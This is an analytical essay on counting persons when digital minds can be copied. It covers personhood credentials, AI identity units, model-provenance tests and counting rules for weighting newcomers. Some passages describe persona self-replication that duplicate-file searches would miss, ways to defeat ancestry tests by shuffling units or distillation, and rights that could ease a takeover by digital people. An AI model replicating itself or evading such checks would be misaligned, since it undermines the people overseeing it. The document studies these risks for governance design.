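### Credentials for human beings

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way for people to show online services that they are human without giving their names. Their proposal builds on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s.

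1. Someone applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person, using evidence that depends on something offline, such as a passport or a visit in person.
2. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before, and then issues one, which the person can keep on their own device.
3. When the holder signs up for a service, the device sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the holder has a valid credential and has not yet used it with this service.
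4. The service knows the holder by a pseudonym that works only there. Even if the issuer and several services pooled their records, they could not use the credential to link the holder's accounts.
5. The credential expires after a while, or the holder has to confirm that it is still theirs, which makes theft and sale less rewarding.

The credentials are meant to limit how many people one person can pretend to be. In 2017, for example, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a public consultation on net neutrality in the United States. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as human offline or break strong cryptography. Neither limit is certain to hold once a superintelligence exists, so it would be safer to issue the credentials well before then.

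A dated credential would suit a frozen roll, because it shows that a human being existed when the issuer checked. But the same design makes it hard to give everyone equal weight. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each with its own limit of one credential per person, so that no single authority has too much power. That is acceptable for a website that only wants to stop someone opening 10,000 accounts. In a count of members, however, a person enrolled with five issuers would have five times the weight of a person enrolled with one, and the privacy protections would make the duplication hard to notice. A single issuer would prevent this, but anyone it turned away could not enrol elsewhere. If it failed to enrol 2% of eight billion people, the roll would omit 160 million.

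Credentials can also be transferred. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services set no limits, with people verifying accounts and then handing them over to AI systems. Buying a credential would help someone who wanted to cast an extra ballot. It would be less useful if the AI consulted the extrapolated volition of the person who had enrolled, because the AI would still count the seller's wishes rather than the buyer's. But the AI would then need to know who had enrolled, which the credential conceals.

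Rules about ancestry conflict with this privacy even more directly, because they require the AI to link people to one another. A holder could perhaps prove they were entitled to a quarter of a vote without revealing anything else, but an unusual weight such as 1/1,024 would narrow down their lineage.

Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being and take no position on whether AI systems could be persons in a moral sense. An upload might therefore fail the check even if it had a strong claim to count. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study with a similar title, describes using iris patterns to establish that someone is a unique human. An iris scan identifies a body, so it would not reveal that someone had put a different mind in that body.

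### What counts as one AI system

A human normally has one body and one continuous stream of memories, so it is obvious where one person ends and another begins. *The Artificial Self*, a LessWrong post about a paper on self-models and identity in AIs, describes several ways to draw this boundary for an AI system. The unit could be a single running instance, such as one conversation. It could be the trained model, meaning the numbers that training produces (developers call them weights, but "parameters" avoids confusion with a member's weight). It could also be a series of successive models, a model together with its memory and tools, or a persona, meaning a character that may appear on more than one model.

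The count depends on whether the rule counts agents, personas or models. Thirty thousand agents that run on one model and play two personas could be 30,000 members, two or one.

*Persona self-replication experiment*, a follow-up post, points out that each idea of the self implies a different idea of self-replication. Someone can create another instance by starting a new conversation, or another copy of a trained model by duplicating its file. A persona could spread without anyone copying files, for example if developers trained a new model on the persona's old conversations. A search for duplicate files would then find nothing, although the new model might have all the same goals as the old one.

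Asking the systems themselves probably won't establish which descends from which, because many of them base their idea of what they are on cues in the conversation. *The Artificial Self* also suggests that models generally prefer coherent identities, but *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports that some models rate certain incoherent identities above coherent ones.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances may share rights and responsibilities, since two of them can be more alike than a person at 20 and the same person at 70. This fits lineage shares, under which the choice of unit affects how a lineage divides its weight but not the total. Under sponsorship, the choice of unit determines how many members someone has to pay for, and under a cap, it determines how many need places.

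### Tests of shared ancestry

Once the designers have chosen a unit, the AI has to identify which systems are related. Existing records are poor. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million, have no documented parent. Researchers have therefore looked for accidental traces that a descendant inherits.

One such trace comes from the start of training, when developers set a model's parameters at random. Training changes these numbers without completely hiding where they began. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each internal unit of one model with the most similar unit of another. Matched units tend to be in the same position in both models if the models are related, and in random order if they are not. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 models, this method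 identified all 69 related pairs. One descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of what its ancestor had received.

A cheat can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't affect how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test that matches the units in two different ways and checks whether the results agree. Shuffling changes both results in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. The second test still recognised a model whichever one of its 32 layers the researchers retrained from scratch, but it lacks the first test's exact guarantee about false positives.

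Neither test can tell a parent from a sibling. Both also treat a *distilled* model as unrelated to its source, because it starts from fresh random weights and learns to imitate the source's outputs. If tests of minds had the same limitation, Dr. Evil could train new minds from scratch to imitate him, and the tests would treat them as unrelated to him.

Other tests use only a model's behaviour. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, ask a suspected descendant 40 multiple-choice questions that its supposed ancestor confidently gets wrong, chosen so that an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistakes. In one example, a true descendant repeated 39 of the ancestor's 40 wrong answers, while an unrelated model repeated 10. On the main benchmark of 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, the method identified 86 of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated pairs.

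Older behavioural methods did far worse on that benchmark, finding 7–19% of the related pairs. One of them came from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which reported finding 80–90% of true relationships in its own experiments, with 90–95% of its positive results correct. Much of the difference came from prompt format, and the older methods improved greatly when every model received the same format. Zhang and colleagues did not test models altered to escape detection, and they warn against using their method as the only basis for attribution.

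Similar behaviour can also mislead, because independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They look for traces of the order in which the ancestor read its training text. A model memorises later passages better, and its descendants retain this pattern. If the developer shuffled the text at random, an unrelated model would match the pattern only by chance. In tests on more than 40 descendants, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The method requires a record of the ancestor's training order, which a secretive copier would not provide.

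Error rates that sound low can be far too high when tests are applied to a whole population. Suppose the AI used tests like these to compare each of eight billion members with all the others. A false-positive rate of 1% would link each person to about 80 million strangers, and even a rate of one in 100 million would link each person to about 80. If the AI then treated everyone connected by a chain of links as one lineage, and the errors were scattered at random, nearly all of humanity would be in a single lineage with a combined weight of one.

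There are about 32 quintillion pairs to compare, so the AI would need a false-positive rate of around 10⁻²⁰ to expect less than one false link. Zhu and colleagues' first test can meet that standard, since its p-values for related pairs were often below 10⁻³⁰⁰. But it works only if the models have the same architecture and nobody has shuffled their units.

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make, so theirs gives no firm answer when the evidence is middling. It found the right parent for all 13 descendants in their benchmark and made no false links in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. These results are encouraging, but a tool that falsely linked unrelated models nearly 3% of the time would still make no false links in 107 comparisons about one time in 20.

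These tests can also handle models that have several parents. Developers often merge models by averaging their parameters, and in one case Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions to within about 0.01 of the published figures. Under lineage shares, a merged mind could draw its weight from its parents in the same proportions, though the AI would still have to find out whether the parents had agreed. Weighting by shared history would require knowing when two minds separated, but most of these tests show only whether they are related.

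### Inspecting the hardware

Such tests can compare only minds that somebody has found. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Counting is a small part of their case. Someone could create, imprison, copy or murder a digital mind inside a computer without outsiders noticing, so Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need something like child protective services.

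Searching the computer that a digital mind runs on would be extremely intrusive, because it could expose every thought the mind has. Bostrom and Shulman reply that the inspector could be a digital mind too. It would have full access, report whether it had found criminal activity, and then delete its memories of the search. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it works.

That answers much of the objection, if people can verify that the published code is what runs on their computer and if nobody saves a copy of the inspector before it forgets. But for a count, the inspector would have to report how many minds it had found and which lineages they belonged to, instead of only a yes or no, so a woman who had copied herself in secret would lose that secret even if she had broken no law.

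Bostrom and Shulman also accept that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Dr. Evil's archive needs only enough storage for a few hundred uploads, and once encrypted it would look like random data. The designers could avoid much of the searching by giving weight only to minds that come forward. Dr. Evil would then have to reveal his copies to benefit from them, and the AI could examine where each one came from. But a mind held prisoner on a private computer can't come forward, and it may have as good a claim as anyone.

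### Letting the AI do the counting

The designers could leave it to the AI to identify who is a copy of whom, and have it count everyone at the moment it takes effect. An AI that could work out what each person would want after long reflection would already know a great deal about their minds, so it could probably recognise most copies. Copiers would also struggle to prepare for detection methods that nobody had yet invented.

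However good the AI was at detection, it would still need to know what to count. It might establish that a model has 30,000 running instances and two personas, and that its developers trained it to imitate an upload. Those facts don't determine whether to count the model as 30,000 members, two, one or none. The AI couldn't put the question to a vote, because the answer determines who may vote. The designers would have to specify what counts as one member and whether imitation counts as descent.

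They would also have to decide what the AI should do when it is unsure whether a mind is a separate person. Giving each mind a weight equal to the probability that it is separate could let a man outweigh everyone else by copying himself. If the AI were 99% sure that a trillion minds were copies of one man, a weight of 0.01 each would add up to ten billion, more than the rest of humanity has. A fixed standard of proof would avoid this, but a 90% standard would give a real newcomer no separate weight if the AI were only 80% sure about her.

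Counting at the last moment also leaves no time for appeals. The AI could publish a provisional count and let people challenge it, but a copier would then learn which of his copies had escaped notice and could make more of the same kind before the final count. An independent check would still be worth having, especially if AI systems can be members, because the AI would otherwise decide how much weight its own copies get.

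## What each rule does to genuinely new persons

Suppose an AI serves 1,000 members, each with a weight of one, and nobody dies. The table below compares the counting rules for this population in four separate cases.

- One member makes 999 copies of himself, who all share his wishes.
- A hundred couples have two children each.
- A firm with ten owners, all of them members, designs 200 minds that have no human ancestor.
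- One member makes a single copy at the age of 40, and the two then live apart for 50 years.

Each rule also needs some settings. The frozen roll closed before any of the newcomers existed, and originals keep their places on it. Under lineage shares, copiers and families divide their weight equally, and a mind with no ancestor gets nothing. Under sponsorship, creators give all their own weight to newcomers, and nobody else contributes. The cap lets each original member add one newcomer, who starts to count after 18 years. Weighting by distinct origin uses the similarity formula, with similarity set at 0.9 among the copier and his copies, 0.5 among the firm's minds, 0.3 between the two people who have lived apart, and zero for every other pair.

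| Rule | Share held by the copier's side | Each child | Each of the firm's minds | The copy after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen roll | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lineage shares | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sponsorship | 0.1% | 1 | 1 for ten, 0 for the rest | 1 |
| Cap and waiting period | 0.2% | 1 | 1 for ten, 0 for the rest | 1 |
| Distinct origin | 0.11% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

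Every rule except headcount stops the copier, so the first column gives little reason to prefer one of those rules to another. They differ much more in the other columns.

The children get full weight under four of the rules, but one of these, sponsorship, leaves their parents with none. Before the births, the 200 parents have 20% of the total weight. Under headcount, the cap and distinct origin, the 100 families end up with a third of it. The other three rules keep them at 20%, so the average person in those families has half a unit. The choice among these three only affects how the families' weight is split between parents and children. A frozen roll gives all of it to the parents, lineage shares divide it evenly, and sponsorship gives all of it to the children.

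The firm's 200 minds do worst. Suppose the owners built them to teach in schools, without considering how they would be counted, and the minds hold a wide range of opinions. Lineage shares exclude all of them. A more generous version would treat each mind as the founder of a new lineage, but together they would then hold 16.7% of the total, and a firm that wanted power could get the same share. Sponsorship and the cap admit ten, who may be no different from the other 190. Distinct origin gives the 200 about two units in total because they share a design, though the firm could secure full weight for each by varying the design enough.

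The copy's result after 50 years depends on how much the two people have changed. Philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence* (2026) examines AI persons who can divide and merge. In an excerpt published as *New in Draft*, he imagines two duplicates who split 20 years ago but have led almost identical lives, perhaps in parallel virtual worlds. He suggests that the death of one might still be much like an ordinary human death, since a spouse loves that particular person and nobody else, however similar. If their similarity were still 0.99, the similarity formula would give each about half a unit. If they had split at age 40, weighting by shared history would give each two thirds of a unit after 20 years and 0.78 after 50.

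These rules all depend on facts such as a date or a payment, not on why somebody made a newcomer. Such facts are easier to establish than motives, but they are the same for an honest firm and a dishonest one.

### Equal moral status and unequal weight

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. The *principle of ontogeny non-discrimination*, which Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that a being's origin makes no difference to its moral status.

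Most of the rules seem to conflict with this, because they can give identical minds different weights. If a mind was on the roll when it closed, it has a weight of one, but an identical copy made the next day has none. Lineage shares, sponsorship and caps can also treat identical minds differently, because they depend on who made a mind and on what terms. The similarity formula gives identical minds the same weight, since they resemble everyone else to the same degree.

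But moral status is different from weight. Bostrom and Shulman give examples of unequal treatment between equals. A doctor might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because she would benefit more from it, and parents may have special obligations to their own children. So an unequal weight needs a justification, but it doesn't by itself deny anyone's status. They also mention possible exceptions to the principle, such as Mary Anne Warren's view that babies and pets gain status from their relationships with people. Such exceptions raise someone's status, so they wouldn't justify lowering a copy's.

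Shulman and Bostrom try to justify limits on digital minds by asking what people would accept for themselves. To the extent that limits on births and on duplicates' votes would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce as easily as software, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds. The limits would apply to anyone who could reproduce that fast, so this test isn't biased against digital minds.

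The test supports some rules much better than others. A bond or a birth quota restricts prospective parents before the new person exists. Shared voting power also restricts the duplicate, who had no part in the decision. People might accept a bond or quota for themselves but refuse shared voting power, particularly if they imagined being the duplicate. A waiting period seems easier to accept, since immigrants already wait for citizenship. Schwitzgebel considers seven years, because 18 seems excessive for a mind that is already mature, but he thinks even a seven-year wait could lead to political chaos after a few elections. A permanent frozen roll does badly, because few parents would agree that their children should never have a say.

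Schwitzgebel also considers designing AI persons so that reproduction takes them about as much time and trouble as it takes humans. Existing institutions could then treat them like anyone else. He admits that the AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive, but it limits how fast people can make new minds, and each new mind still gets an equal say.

Whether a rule is acceptable also depends on who is judging it. The 1,000 original members would gladly agree to limit the weight of copies. But suppose someone must choose a rule without knowing which of the 1,999 minds in the first case they will be. They have about an even chance of being a copy, which seems a good reason to demand full weight for copies. However, the copier made the copies to gain influence, and he would probably not have made them if they had brought him none. The person choosing would then have had almost no chance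 of being a copy. This reasoning therefore supports strict rules for minds that people make only to gain weight, but not for minds that people would have made anyway, like the children and the firm's teachers.

### Punishing the copy for its maker's act

Bostrom and Shulman allow for limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. An obvious objection is that the copies did nothing illegal. Lawmakers once similarly denied inheritances and other benefits to the children of unmarried parents, partly to discourage sex outside marriage. In *Weber v. Aetna* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana rule that put some of these children behind other children in claims for a father's death at work. The Court said that no child is responsible for their own birth, and that penalising the child is an unjust and ineffectual way to deter the parent.

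The complaint about injustice also applies to copies, but the complaint about ineffectiveness mostly doesn't. Few couples considered compensation law when deciding whether to have sex, but a man who makes 999 copies to gain weight in shared decisions has no reason to make them if they bring him none. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threats of personal punishment may not deter groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, so sanctions might have to target the goal or the minds' creators instead. Withholding weight targets the goal and leaves the copies with their other rights.

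Lineage shares are still unfair to a copy who no longer holds the goal. If one of the 999 comes to believe that her maker is wrong, she has only a thousandth of a vote to use against him, because the rule is based on the assumption that she agrees with him. The AI could give a full vote to copies who show that they have changed their minds. But then the weight of a copy's vote would depend on her opinions, and copies who had thought just as carefully and still agreed with their maker would not get a full vote.

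The allowance covers only copies made illegally and in large numbers, so it could apply only to the first case in the table. It gives no reason to withhold weight from a teacher whom a firm designed lawfully, or from someone who was duplicated only once, 50 years ago.

### Protection without an equal say

The loss of weight would matter less if newcomers could live well without it. In an earlier interview, *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the New York University philosopher distinguishes *stakeholders*, whose interests a decision should take into account, from *participants*, who help make it. He also separates rights that people have everywhere, such as the right not to suffer needless harm, from political rights in a particular community. An AI could therefore treat every mind in the four cases as a stakeholder while giving only some of them weight.

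Schwitzgebel gives an example of why such protection would be needed. Shriya loves science and hates housework, so she duplicates herself and leaves the duplicate, who also hates housework, at home to do the chores. The duplicate needs the right to leave and probably half of Shriya's money. A vote on how a superintelligence should shape the future would not help her much.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for rights of this kind, including rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans. It also suggests a possible ban on reloading saved copies of people who had objected to being reloaded. But it warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. One response is to separate welfare from control, though anyone with property can use it to gain influence.

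Protecting everyone's welfare also raises a counting problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a state paid everyone an equal basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive as digital minds multiplied. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many states pay disabled people more because their needs are greater, so they could also pay humans more than digital minds that are cheaper to support. That seems right, but the total cost would rise with every new mind, so an AI that guaranteed everyone a good life would still need quotas or bonds.

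A more serious objection is that people without a say are poorly protected. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that the interests of people excluded from the vote are always in danger of being overlooked. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, apply a similar argument to Emma, an emulated human brain that a fictional company trains and sells. The company could appoint a welfare officer to defend her interests. They think this may well be necessary but is "very far from sufficient", because Emma is also subject to laws and political systems outside the company. The company can't ensure that she is properly represented in all of them, or that nobody will put her to work in a country where she has no representation. Schwitzgebel likewise says that a duplicate without citizenship or a vote is not fully equal to her original.

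Expert forecasts suggest that voters might not do much to protect digital minds. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts what citizens would think ten years after the first digital mind. About 50 people answered each of these questions. The median forecasts were that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds and that 30% would support civil rights beyond that. The respondents disagreed widely, and nobody yet knows how to predict opinion about minds that don't exist. Another median forecast was that 11.5% of digital minds would systematically deny having experiences they did have, which would make them unreliable at reporting their own mistreatment.

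A superintelligence might be a better guardian than a company or an electorate, because it could understand what each newcomer needed and its designers could make basic protections impossible for members to vote away. But whoever wrote those protections might get them wrong. For example, they might forbid merging two minds because they thought of merging as a kind of death. If the newcomers came to see it as more like marriage, they could not vote to change the rule.

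A vote doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent may not protect AIs when someone has engineered the consent. They also worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Even if each of those minds had a full vote, they might all vote to continue the arrangement.

Some philosophers would object to excluding newcomers even if they were treated perfectly. John Rawls thought that citizens are equals because they have a sense of justice and can form and revise their own idea of a good life. Animals lack these capacities, so people owe them humane treatment but don't have to justify society's rules to them. On his view, a designed mind with both capacities would be a citizen, and an AI that looked after her but gave her no say would be treating her like a well-kept animal.

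Giving newcomers a partial say might help. The AI could let them vote on matters that mainly concern their own lives, such as whether anyone may edit their memories, and leave other decisions to the full members. A trillion copies would win every vote on those matters, but that would not give them control over anyone else. But many decisions affect both groups, including how to divide land and energy.

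### Reserving half the weight for incumbents

The AI could also combine two rules. Suppose it reserves half of all the weight for incumbents, who share it equally, and divides the other half equally among everyone, including the incumbents. With *n* incumbents and *m* newcomers, each newcomer's share of the total is

1 / (2(*n* + *m*)),

and each incumbent has that much plus 1/(2*n*). However many newcomers arrive, together they always have less than half.

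That protects the incumbents if they act together. It protects them less well if one of them is creating the newcomers, because he keeps his own part of the reserved half. The table shows the share that one of 1,000 members can gain for his side by copying himself.

| Copies made | Share under headcount | Share with half reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 50% | 25% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 45% |
| 99,000 | 99% | 49.6% |
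| 998,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

With one more copy, he has a majority. In general, a faction with a fraction *f* of the incumbents needs

*n*(1 − 2*f*) / *f*

copies to reach half the total weight, which is 1/*f* times as many as under headcount. The faction of 100 in 1,000 would need 8,000 copies instead of 800. A larger reserve could stop it completely. If the AI reserved more than about 56% of the weight for incumbents, that faction could never reach half.

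Dr. Evil would need about 64 quintillion copies to hold half the weight against eight billion people, and he can store only a trillion. But a trillion copies would give him 49.6% of the weight, so he could win any majority vote in which 1% of the others' weight was on his side. The reserve prevents him from controlling everything alone, but he would still win almost every vote on which other people disagreed.

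This rule gives genuinely new persons more weight than a frozen roll would, but less than headcount would. In the example of the 100 families, each of the 1,000 incumbents would have 2.2 times the weight of each child. The gap grows as more people arrive. With ten newcomers for every incumbent, an incumbent would count 12 times as much as a newcomer. Few people would accept such a rule for their own descendants if it were permanent.

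The AI could shrink the reserve as incumbents died, so that the survivors didn't gain from the deaths. When half of them had died, it would reserve a quarter of the weight instead of half. The privilege would end when the last incumbent died, which might never happen if the AI cured ageing.

A reserve may be more useful as a backup for another rule. If lineage shares determined only half of the weight and the AI reserved the other half for incumbents, a billion untraced copies of Dr. Evil would have less than 6% instead of 11%.

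Bostrom and Shulman suggest minimum allocations of resources, rather than votes, for existing humans. They describe the case for each allocation as plausible but weaker than the case for the one before.

1. Everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life.
2. Everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
3. Humans who already exist should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%, and share it widely.

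For eight billion people, the second minimum comes to 0.0008% of the total. The third would give each person 12,500 times as much on average. Even a small fraction could be an enormous amount. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that giving humans 0.01% of all resources, and the rest to digital minds that gain far more well-being from them, might be at least 90% as good for humans as giving humans everything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* notes that they don't explain why. Presumably the reason is that extra wealth does little for people who already have a great deal. But that reasoning applies only to what people want for themselves. A man who wants every city in the universe to look a certain way would get very little of what he wants from such a small share.

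Holding 10% of the votes would protect incumbents much less than holding 10% of the resources. Newcomers could outvote them on any proposal that needed no more than 90% support, including one to take their resources. A guaranteed share of resources wouldn't shrink as newcomers multiplied, but it would protect incumbents only if newcomers couldn't vote to abolish it. Bostrom and Shulman think advanced AI could enforce a permanent constitution, so such a guarantee may be possible. The same method could protect newcomers if only incumbents had voting weight. In either case, the protected group wouldn't have enough votes to change the guarantee, so they would depend on whoever wrote it having foreseen what they would want.
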